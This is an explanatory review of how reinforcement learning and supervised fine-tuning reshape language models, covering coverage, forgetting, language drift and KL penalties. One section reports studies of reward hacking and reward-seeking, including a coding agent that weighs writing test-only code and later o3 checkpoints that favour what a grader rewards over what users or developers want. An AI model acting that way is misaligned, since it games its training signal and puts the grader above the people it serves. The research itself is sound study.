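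The two experiments gave different results for RFT. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, RFT did much worse than GRPO. Here, a version of RFT that drew new samples for every batch reached 9.6%, statistically indistinguishable from GRPO, while one that reused samples from the starting model throughout reached only 2.4%. Training on recent samples from the model may therefore matter more than also learning from wrong answers.

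Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the advantage of reasoning models grows with the length of the search. They gave DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 pairs of patent codes and asked for the nearest category containing both. They scored recall of the correct path from 0 to 1. V3 led by 0.14 on two-step paths, while R1 led by about 0.11 on six-step paths. Each length had only 20 questions, so the trend is tentative.

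### More confident wrong answers

None of these experiments rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Even a wild guess is therefore at least as good as an admission of ignorance. If a wrong answer costs c instead, guessing pays only when

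p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this kind in *TruthRL* and reported fewer false answers than with a binary reward.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that lacked the information needed for a solution. Standard RL cut the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data restored much of the models' tendency to decline. The size of the effect may differ for factual questions, but the incentive to answer rather than decline is the same.

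Yang and colleagues could not have detected this problem, because their prompt required an answer and their grading model marked answers only as correct or incorrect. A model could have gained ten points of accuracy while losing the ability to recognise questions it could not answer. This could make an agent worse overall, because an agent that recognises it doesn't know an answer can search for it. A developer who trains for recall should therefore count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, before and after training.

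### Habits the starting model already has

RL can reinforce a problem-solving method only if the model sometimes uses it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same RL training on Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and back out of dead ends, while Llama rarely did either.

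Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model on a small number of examples that displayed such habits. After that, RL brought it up to the Qwen model's level. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, which suggests that the habits themselves caused the improvement. RL will therefore struggle to teach the shopping agent to reread the request before buying if the starting model never does so.

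RL can also strengthen one behaviour learned in pretraining at the expense of others. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematics data in recognisably different formats, with some solutions written as short programs and others as prose. RL quickly drove each model towards a single format, and accuracy usually rose at the same time. The format depended partly on model size, with smaller models tending towards code and larger ones towards prose.

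A simple calculation shows how one method can crowd out another that works equally well. Suppose a model uses method A 60% of the time, method B 10% and method C 30%. A and B each succeed half the time, and C never does. Suppose also that each method has its own adjustable score, and that a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the basic form of policy-gradient RL, the expected change in a method's score is proportional to

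probability of the method × (its success rate − average success rate)

The average success rate is 0.35, so the changes are 0.09 for A, 0.015 for B and −0.105 for C. A gains six times as much as B only because the model tries it six times as often. Even if B succeeded 80% of the time, the gap between them would widen at first, with A gaining 0.072 and B gaining 0.042. The gap would start to narrow shortly before the average success rate reached 50%, when A would stop gaining, but only if B still appeared in the samples. With eight rollouts per task, a method that the model uses 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups.

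The research group Geodesic illustrates such "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. A real network does not have a separate score for each method, so training on one method can also strengthen or weaken similar ones. The calculation is a reason to expect narrowing, but it can't be used to predict how much will occur in a given run.

### The dispute over coverage

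If RL mostly favours methods the model already uses, it should raise accuracy on single attempts without increasing the number of problems the model can solve at least occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up as the number of attempts grew and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but had put some other solutions out of reach.

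A weakness of this comparison is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Every answer in the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues found valid solutions when they inspected some of the reasoning, and luck cannot easily explain their programming results. However, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and a language model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, an RL-trained Qwen model outperformed its starting model on AIME even at large k.

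Another possibility is that most RL runs are too short and too narrow to add much. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. The trained model solved some puzzles that its starting model had failed in every attempt. Not every such case shows a new way of reasoning, because a model can also score zero by never producing the required format. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, and coverage still shrank on some mathematics tests.

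In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in chess, where they could observe the probability a model gave each legal move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning examples written as sequences of moves, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. The test puzzles were new to the models, so any change reflected something carried over from other positions.

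On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also strengthened the most probable wrong move and left the correct one outside the top three more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones, probably because the model had learned from other puzzles that moves of that type tend to work. In the larger models these effects roughly cancelled out, so pass@1 rose throughout training while pass@16 stayed almost flat and occasionally fell.

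These results do not settle the dispute, because the model may still find a move with a probability below 5% if it has enough attempts. If the probability is 2%, the model has a 73% chance of finding the move at least once in 64 attempts. Someone who looks at single attempts would say RL had discovered the move, while someone who looks at pass@64 would say the model could already find it. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how rare an ability must be to count as missing.

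### What decides between sharpening and expansion

RL can also help a model complete tasks it almost never completed before by making the steps it can already perform more reliable. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task once in 100,000 attempts on average and has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the whole task 59% of the time. Shen, Li and colleagues cite experiments by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which RL combined pretrained skills into new ones. Such gains may be especially important for agents, whose tasks often have many steps.

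The outcome of RL probably depends most on the starting model's success rate, because RL gets little signal from tasks that the model almost always solves or never solves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested the range between these extremes in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using synthetic tasks to control exactly what a model had seen in pretraining. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were difficult but not out of reach.

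Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from RL. In the chess experiments, the better a model predicted human games before RL, the more puzzles it solved afterward, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. For the larger models, additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same amount of compute for RL. Shen, Li and colleagues found similar relationships for pass@1 in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. RL may therefore not make up for a narrow starting model when a developer wants an agent with many different methods.

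The range of training tasks also matters. Training on only one kind of mathematics problem does not reward methods that work elsewhere. ProRL's wide mixture of tasks may explain part of its success, but so may its KL penalty, changing reference policy and unusually long training. The experiment changed all of these together, so it cannot separate their effects. Narrowing is most likely to appear on problems the starting model rarely solved, and replaying earlier successes is one possible remedy.

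### Reasoning that people cannot read

Models trained heavily with RL also sometimes reason in text that is difficult or impossible for people to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RL without prior SFT, switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) also cites Jose (2025), which found that frontier models did considerably worse when their unreadable passages were removed. The passages therefore seem to help the models.

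Sullivan and Koller measure drift as KL(human || model), averaged over prompts, where "human" is an idealised distribution of the reasoning and answers people would write. They prove that drift has no upper limit if the reward depends only on the final answer, because the model can replace its reasoning with anything that leads to the same answer without changing its reward. Under SFT, drift is bounded because the model must keep giving reasonable probability to the reasoning in the training examples.

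This result shows what the reward allows, but it is little evidence of what training normally does. The proof covers any sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that no training algorithm would produce. In practice, RL starts from a model that writes readable text, and training may put little pressure on it to change. Sullivan and Koller therefore compared RL with SFT in experiments. They found more drift under RL when the task required behaviour that could not be elicited from the starting model, and separate runs from the same model developed different peculiarities.

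Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. The theorem is weak evidence for this, because its measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. If people answer a hard question correctly half the time and a model does so with a probability of 0.999, the model has drifted by about 2.76 nats, even when its reasoning is in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers. Better evidence is that an extra reward for keeping to one language made DeepSeek's model easier to read but slightly lowered its performance.

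### Strategies aimed at the reward

A common conjecture is that light RL strengthens human-like ways of working, while heavy RL replaces them with whatever strategies earn reward. Supporters often cite unreadable reasoning, but this does not establish the conjecture. A reward based only on the final answer does not encourage readable reasoning, so a model could follow a familiar strategy in unfamiliar language. Researchers would need evidence about the model's goals to support the conjecture.

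Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on that reasoning. For example, a coding agent might consider writing code that only passes the tests, decide that a grader would notice, and solve the task properly. This agent is seeking reward without hacking it. Its behaviour looks as intended, so researchers could not detect the change in strategy from success rates alone.

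*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The intuition is that a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help everywhere. If a run of 1,000 updates covers 10 environments equally, only 100 updates can reinforce each environment's trick, and with 100 environments that falls to 10. All 1,000 updates can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere, however many environments there are.

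*Physics of RL* develops a similar hypothesis in a toy model, where reward-seeking reasoning can start very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The required variety follows roughly a power law in the reasoning's initial rarity. The toy model shows that this could happen, but not how common such reasoning is in a real starting model or how well it works there. Varied training should also favour some strategies that developers want, such as reading instructions carefully and checking one's work, because they help in most environments.

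Apollo Research and OpenAI found more direct evidence of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took checkpoints from different stages of one RL run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and fine-tuned each on invented documents. These taught it that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later checkpoints more often chose the behavior the grader favored.

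The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL for it to appear, or the original result may depend on something specific to o3. Both experiments measured whom a model tries to please, not whether it had lost its earlier ways of solving problems. A reward-seeking shopping agent might still know how to compare products carefully, but do so only when it expects the grader to reward it.

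## Choosing between imitation and learning from the model's own attempts

A developer can teach an agent a new task with SFT, which gives it examples of good behaviour to reproduce, or with RL, which rewards its successful attempts. In many experiments the two methods reach similar scores on the new task, but SFT does more damage to other abilities. The leading explanation is that RL trains the model on its own outputs. However, two studies from late 2026 suggest that much of the reported damage came from setting the SFT learning rate too high.

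### What each method trains on

For a prompt x, let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y. The two methods minimise these losses:

SFT loss = − average of log π(y | x), over example responses y

RL loss = − average of A(x, y) × log π(y | x), over responses y sampled from the model

Here A(x, y) is the advantage, as in GRPO. The losses differ in two ways. SFT uses responses from a fixed outside source, such as a person or a stronger model, while RL uses responses from the current model, so its training data change as the model does. SFT also makes every response in its data more likely, while RL makes the model's worse responses less likely. If the advantage is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, RL amounts to SFT on the model's own correct responses.

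The source of the responses matters most for answers the model would rarely give. *Simple Recipe Works*, a 2026 study of robot-control models, points out that SFT raises the probability of a demonstrated action however small it was at the start. If an answer has a probability of 0.001, SFT trains the model on it every time the example appears, whereas RL does so about once in 1,000 attempts.

### RL's Razor

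Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For SFT, they collected correct solutions from DeepSeek R1 for the mathematics and from GPT-4o for the chemistry. They varied the learning rate and other settings, then compared the best combinations of new-task score and retention from each method. They measured retention as the average score on the six tests named earlier. RL improved new-task scores with almost no loss in retention, while SFT improved them only with a substantial loss. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in retention.

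Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and has to name any digit with the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task together with recognising pictures of clothes. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes. One version of SFT trained it to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while RL rewarded any correct answer.

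Forgetting closely followed KL(starting || trained), measured on the digits. In this toy task, a single curve based on this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%. A reliable link between KL and forgetting would be useful because a developer can measure KL on the new task without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

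Shenfeld and colleagues also tested this link directly in the toy task. For each picture, they calculated which mixture of correct answers would change the network's behaviour least, and used those answers for SFT. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than RL. Ordinary SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as much forgetting as RL. In this task, forgetting depended on which correct answers the network learned to give.

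The remaining question was which of the two differences between the losses protects a model under RL. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of the responses | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

REINFORCE is a basic RL algorithm, and the 1–0 version ignores failures. SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct response to a wrong one. The two methods in the top row forgot much less than the two in the bottom row, whether or not they learned from failures. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because SimPO uses a different loss function from the others. But 1–0 REINFORCE retained about as much as GRPO, so penalising failures probably does not explain why old abilities are preserved.

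### Why a model's own answers move it less

Suppose 40% of the starting model's outputs for a prompt are correct. The closest model that is always correct keeps those outputs in their original proportions and drops the rest. Each correct output becomes 2.5 times as likely, so the divergence is:

KL(trained || starting) = log(1 / 0.4) = −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92 nats

Now suppose SFT teaches the model to always give one particular correct answer, which had a probability of 0.05. That answer becomes 20 times as likely, so the divergence is −log 0.05, or about 3.0 nats. Both models are always right, so the extra 2.1 nats come entirely from no longer giving the other correct answers.

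Shenfeld and colleagues call RL's tendency to find the closer solution "RL's Razor", and prove that RL converges on the closest correct model under certain conditions. One condition is that each round of training fits the model almost exactly to its own successful outputs. Ordinary RL instead takes small steps, which favour correct answers that were already common, as in the earlier example of methods A and B. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't meet another of the conditions. The proof gives a good reason to expect less drift from RL than from arbitrary demonstrations, but it doesn't show that GRPO finds the closest solution.

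The proof uses KL(trained || starting), but in the experiments the best predictor of forgetting was the opposite direction, KL(starting || trained). That direction is infinite for a model that never gives a wrong answer, because the starting model sometimes does. If both trained models in the example instead leave a total probability of 0.01 on the outputs they have mostly dropped, spread in the original proportions, KL(starting || trained) is about 2.1 nats for the model that keeps all the correct answers and 4.2 nats for the model that keeps one.

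The ranking is therefore the same in both directions of KL divergence. More generally, if a model could represent any distribution, the closest model with a given success rate would be the same in either direction. In the toy task, KL(trained || starting) predicted forgetting nearly as well as KL(starting || trained), with an R² of 0.93. The mismatch probably leaves only a small gap in the argument.

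### Moving one peak and leaving the other

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or the number game Countdown, and tested it on the other two, a mathematics test and two safety tests. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions, SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised the MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered the average on the other tests by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the others.

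One explanation treats a model's behaviour as a probability distribution with two peaks, one for old abilities and one for the new task. SFT minimises KL(target || model), which moves probability away from the old peak to cover the demonstrations. RL with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(model || target). This objective is "mode-seeking", meaning it favours concentrating on peaks of the target over covering all of it, so the model can shift its new peak into place while leaving the old one alone.

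Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, training until the model overlapped with 90% more of the new target than at the start. The SFT version lost 12 percentage points of its overlap with the old peak, and the RL version lost almost none. But when the model had only a single peak, RL forgot slightly more than SFT (70 points compared with 64). RL also began to forget with two peaks when the new target was further from the model's starting behaviour.

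The simulation gives the model a separate peak to adjust for the new task, whereas a real network uses shared weights for old and new abilities. The simulation therefore assumes much of the protection it is meant to explain. The equivalence between RL and minimizing KL(model || target) also requires a KL penalty, but removing the penalty made little difference in the language-model experiments, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Mode-seeking helps illustrate how RL might preserve old abilities, but the evidence that training on the model's own outputs matters comes from the experiments.

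One of those experiments replaced GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which does not compare each attempt with the group average. The model learned less than with GRPO but usually forgot a similarly small amount. Chen and colleagues therefore ruled out the KL penalty and the advantage calculation as the main causes of the low forgetting, which left the source of the data as the remaining explanation.

They also found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had. The correlation between KL(starting || trained) and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. They calculated this across different models and tasks, with KL values from 0.4 to more than 1,200, which could hide a closer relationship within each task. But even within one task, a smaller KL sometimes came with more forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on MMLU, SFT on its own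 saved answers had a KL of 39 and caused 34.6 points of forgetting, while SFT on the larger model's answers had a KL of 48 and caused 28.9 points.

That result is hard to reconcile with RL's Razor. Chen and colleagues produced the saved answers by sampling five per question from the starting model and keeping the correct ones. On average, this filtering yields exactly the distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues identify as closest to the starting model, so training on those answers should have caused very little forgetting. A likely reason for the greater forgetting is that the model trained repeatedly on a few fixed answers and learned those instead of the full range of correct ones.

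Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT has the current model generate new answers at the start of each epoch (a pass through the training questions), then uses the correct ones for SFT. Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Approximately on-policy data may therefore be enough to limit forgetting, and generating it once per epoch is simpler and more efficient than doing so at every step.

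### How much of the damage comes from the settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that earlier comparisons made SFT look worse than it is. They reran several experiments from *Retaining by Doing*, first with the learning rates in that paper's published training script and then with lower learning rates and smaller batches. Each cell in the table below gives the change in the new-task score, followed by the average change on the other tests, both in percentage points.

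| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

In the first row, the learning rate fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 128 to 16. These changes alone eliminated a 33-point loss and improved the new-task score. GRPO still retained more in the smaller model, without a similar search for better settings.

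Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated the two factors more cleanly by varying the learning rate independently of whose outputs the model trained on. They used distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's token probabilities. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11.2–14.0 points, and training on the small model's own outputs gave no consistent protection. Because the larger model supplied a full set of probabilities for every token and came from the same family as the small one, these results may understate the losses from ordinary SFT on demonstrations from an unrelated source.

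These studies weaken the claim that SFT inevitably causes catastrophic forgetting, but they don't fully account for RL's advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried learning rates as low as 10⁻⁵ and batches as small as 16 in their SFT runs, and still found a gap between the best SFT and RL models. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun that comparison. Iterative-SFT also forgot less than SFT on saved answers, and the obvious difference between them was how recently the model had produced the data.

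Training on a model's own outputs also helped in the hardest case Joshi and colleagues tested, learning to answer American bar exam questions. They compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which turns demonstrations into feedback on the model's own attempts. When losses on other abilities were limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam and SDFT gained 18.5. On chemistry and tool use, both methods gained about the same under that limit. Training on a model's own outputs may matter most when the new task requires a large change in behaviour.

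Much of the loss may also be suppression. At the highest learning rate in the experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores fell by 20–49 points on free-response tests but by 3–8 points on multiple-choice tests. After Chen and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, its win rate on a conversation test fell from 41.6% to 0%. The model more likely started answering everything as if it were a number puzzle than lost all the knowledge it needs for conversation.

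### Skipped updates, style and circuits

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another, using either SFT or GRPO. By the end, the model had dropped an average of 10.4 points from its best score on each task with SFT, and 2.3 points with GRPO. Its score on MMLU-Pro fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT but rose slightly with GRPO. RL does not always do this well, and Luo and colleagues found clear forgetting across a different sequence of tasks.

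In the current version of their paper, Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to updates that RL skips. GRPO skips questions on which every attempt earns the same reward, whereas SFT keeps pushing the model towards the given answer, even on questions that it already answers correctly or has no chance of answering correctly. Part of this explanation is compatible with the others, because any RL method that trains on a model's own correct outputs skips questions that the model never answers correctly. The conflict is over questions that the model always answers correctly. REINFORCE without a baseline does update on these, yet it still caused little forgetting in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, which suggests that skipping them is not essential.

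The direct evidence for skipped updates is also mixed. When Lai and colleagues removed questions that the model never answered correctly before training, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those questions had caused harmful updates, removing them should have reduced forgetting. Their comparison with SFT has two other weaknesses: SFT's learning rate was ten times RL's, and each result comes from a single run.

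Their results also show that on-policy training doesn't guarantee retention. ReMax, another RL method that samples from the current model, lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points when the prompt asked for reasoning, but raised it by 1.0 point when the prompt asked for a direct answer. Since a different prompt brought the ability back, training had suppressed it without erasing it.

SFT may also cause forgetting by teaching style along with content. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that demonstrations can cause forgetting even when they are all correct, because fitting their style shifts the boundaries between answers. This fits well with RL's Razor. A demonstration in unfamiliar wording is improbable under the starting model, so learning to reproduce it requires a large change unrelated to the answer.

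In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared how RL and SFT change a model internally. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with each method and searched for its "circuit", the set of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that produces its answers. The starting model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. After RL, the new circuit included about 68% of those heads, compared with 52% after SFT. The RL model forgot less than the SFT model even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the starting model's, which appears to contradict RL's Razor.

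The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because they measured KL on the retention tests, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task. The overlap figures also need to be compared with chance. A random set of heads as large as the SFT circuit would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and one as large as the RL circuit would include 51%. The SFT overlap is therefore only slightly above chance. Either SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the search finds a somewhat different circuit each time. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would help show which.

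The RL run also began from the SFT model, so it may have restored heads that SFT had displaced instead of preserving them throughout. The circuit studied was for chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, not for the abilities at risk. The study offers a promising way to investigate forgetting, but it covers only attention heads in one small model, so it provides little evidence yet about the cause.

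### When a model needs demonstrations

The first step in choosing a method is to sample the starting model many times on the new tasks and count its successes. If it succeeds at least occasionally on most of them, RL is usually the safer choice, and Iterative-SFT is an alternative that takes less compute. If it almost never succeeds, RL has almost nothing to reinforce, so the developer needs demonstrations.

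The formula for the closest correct model also shows why tasks the model rarely solves are risky under any training method. If only one output in 1,000 is correct, making the model always correct requires a KL divergence of at least −log 0.001, or 6.9 nats, from the original model. Some of the extra drift under SFT may therefore come from the kind of task that needs SFT.

Demonstrations can supply missing facts or unfamiliar procedures. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, the starting model correctly answered 21.8% of questions about medical pathology images. GRPO raised this to 41.3% and SFT to 62.2%. SFT probably did better in part because it gave the model medical content it lacked, though it may also have taught the expected phrasing. A shopping agent that never selects an option before buying might need only a few demonstrations of that step. Once the agent sometimes completes a purchase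 correctly, the developer can switch to RL.

The developer can also reduce the damage by having the model rewrite the demonstrations. For example, the developer can put the correct solution in the prompt, ask the model to solve the task in its own words, check the result, and then train on the new response without the solution in the prompt. For the shopping agent, this could mean keeping a human's successful clicks but letting the model write the reasoning before each one. Suppose a demonstration has 100 tokens and the starting model gives each a typical probability of 0.2, for a total negative log-probability of 161 nats. If the rewritten version has the same length and a typical probability of 0.6 per token, its total is 51 nats, so more than two thirds of the original figure came from the wording.

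Some direct evidence supports using familiar text. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), whose work Lai and colleagues discuss, found that SFT causes less forgetting when its examples contain reasoning that the starting model already finds fairly probable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. However, the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, so it may also have had more to forget. Rewriting also carries a risk, because a model that has seen the solution may invent reasoning that doesn't lead to it, and a program that checks only the final answer won't detect this.

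SDFT uses demonstrations without training the model on their wording. The model attempts the task without seeing the demonstration, and is trained to match the next-token probabilities that a slowly updated copy of it, with the demonstration in its prompt, gives at each step of the attempt. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, training with SDFT took about 1.9 times as much computation as training with SFT. SDFT also needs tuning, because it too caused severe forgetting at high learning rates.

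Whichever examples developers use, they should choose training settings based on retention as well as the new-task score. Joshi and colleagues add the change in the new-task score to the change in scores on other tasks, then pick the settings with the highest total. On chemistry, SFT settings chosen only for the new task gained 2.2 more points on it than settings chosen by the total, but lost 7.1 more points on other tasks.

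They also suggest a shorter search, in which the developer starts with a small batch and a learning rate in the middle of the range, then lowers the rate if other abilities fall by more than 2 points and raises it if they don't. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best total on the bar exam. Three retention tests were enough to choose the same settings as all nine, though none of the nine measures free recall of facts.

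## Setting a KL penalty and choosing where to apply it

RL on a model's own attempts tends to keep it near its starting point, but the reward doesn't require this. Many developers therefore penalize the model's KL divergence from a reference policy, which is a frozen model, usually the starting one. The penalty limits drift on the training prompts, but it gives much weaker protection to methods the model rarely uses and to abilities the training prompts never require. Several recent recipes omit the penalty.

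### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt, the model is trained to maximise:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy || reference)

The coefficient β sets how much the average reward must rise to justify each nat of drift from the reference. If β is 0.1, drifting by one nat must raise the average reward by more than 0.1 to be worthwhile.

This objective has an exact solution. Writing π(y) for the policy's probability of response y, ref(y) for the reference's and r(y) for the reward, the objective is:

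Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β × log( π(y) / ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / [ ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The product in square brackets doesn't sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one:

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β × log Z − β × KL(π || π*). Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest when the two distributions are identical. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which Lambert calls the "reward-tilted reference".

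Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the reward's evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses and need not keep any variety among them. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to an agent's whole rollout. For example, a shop's website responds to a given click in the same way whichever model made it, so the probabilities of the pages cancel, and only the tokens the model wrote count towards the KL.

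Suppose the shopping agent's starting model fails 60% of the time, succeeds with method A (a precise query) 30% of the time, and succeeds with method B (reading product descriptions) 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of succeeding with each method by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling.

| | Failure | Method A | Method B |
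|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | less than 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A remains three times as common as B at either value of β. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the closest correct model from the discussion of RL's Razor, which gives failures zero probability and keeps all other responses in their original proportions. Korbak and colleagues note that a developer can also sample from such a target without training, by generating responses from the original model and discarding the unacceptable ones. This takes more compute at each use, but it can't cause forgetting.

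### Why rare methods can still disappear

The optimum keeps the reference's proportions. To make A and B equally common, a developer would have to add β × log 3 (0.55 when β is 0.5) to B's reward.

Even the 3:1 ratio depends on equal rewards. If B earns only 0.9 because the reward deducts a little for extra steps, the ratio rises to about 8:1 with β = 0.1 and to about 66,000:1 with β = 0.01. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that once the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts almost all its probability on one strategy.

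Training also may not reach the optimum. In the simplified setting used earlier, where each method has its own adjustable score, the penalty pushes B's score up in proportion to:

B's probability × [ KL − log( B's probability / B's reference probability ) ]

If the agent now hardly ever fails and uses B 5% of the time, this comes to 0.088. If it uses B only 0.1% of the time, this falls to 0.0058, about 15 times weaker, although B is further from its original 10%. B would also be missing from more than 99% of groups of eight rollouts.

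Experiments show the same weakness. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked KL in both directions while raising β. KL(policy || reference), the quantity in the penalty, shrank drastically, but KL(reference || policy), which grows when the model abandons old behaviour, fell much more slowly. A model can therefore lose several methods even when the KL measured during training is low. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work which found that RL with a KL penalty amplifies the starting model's imbalance among correct answers, although the exact optimum would preserve it.

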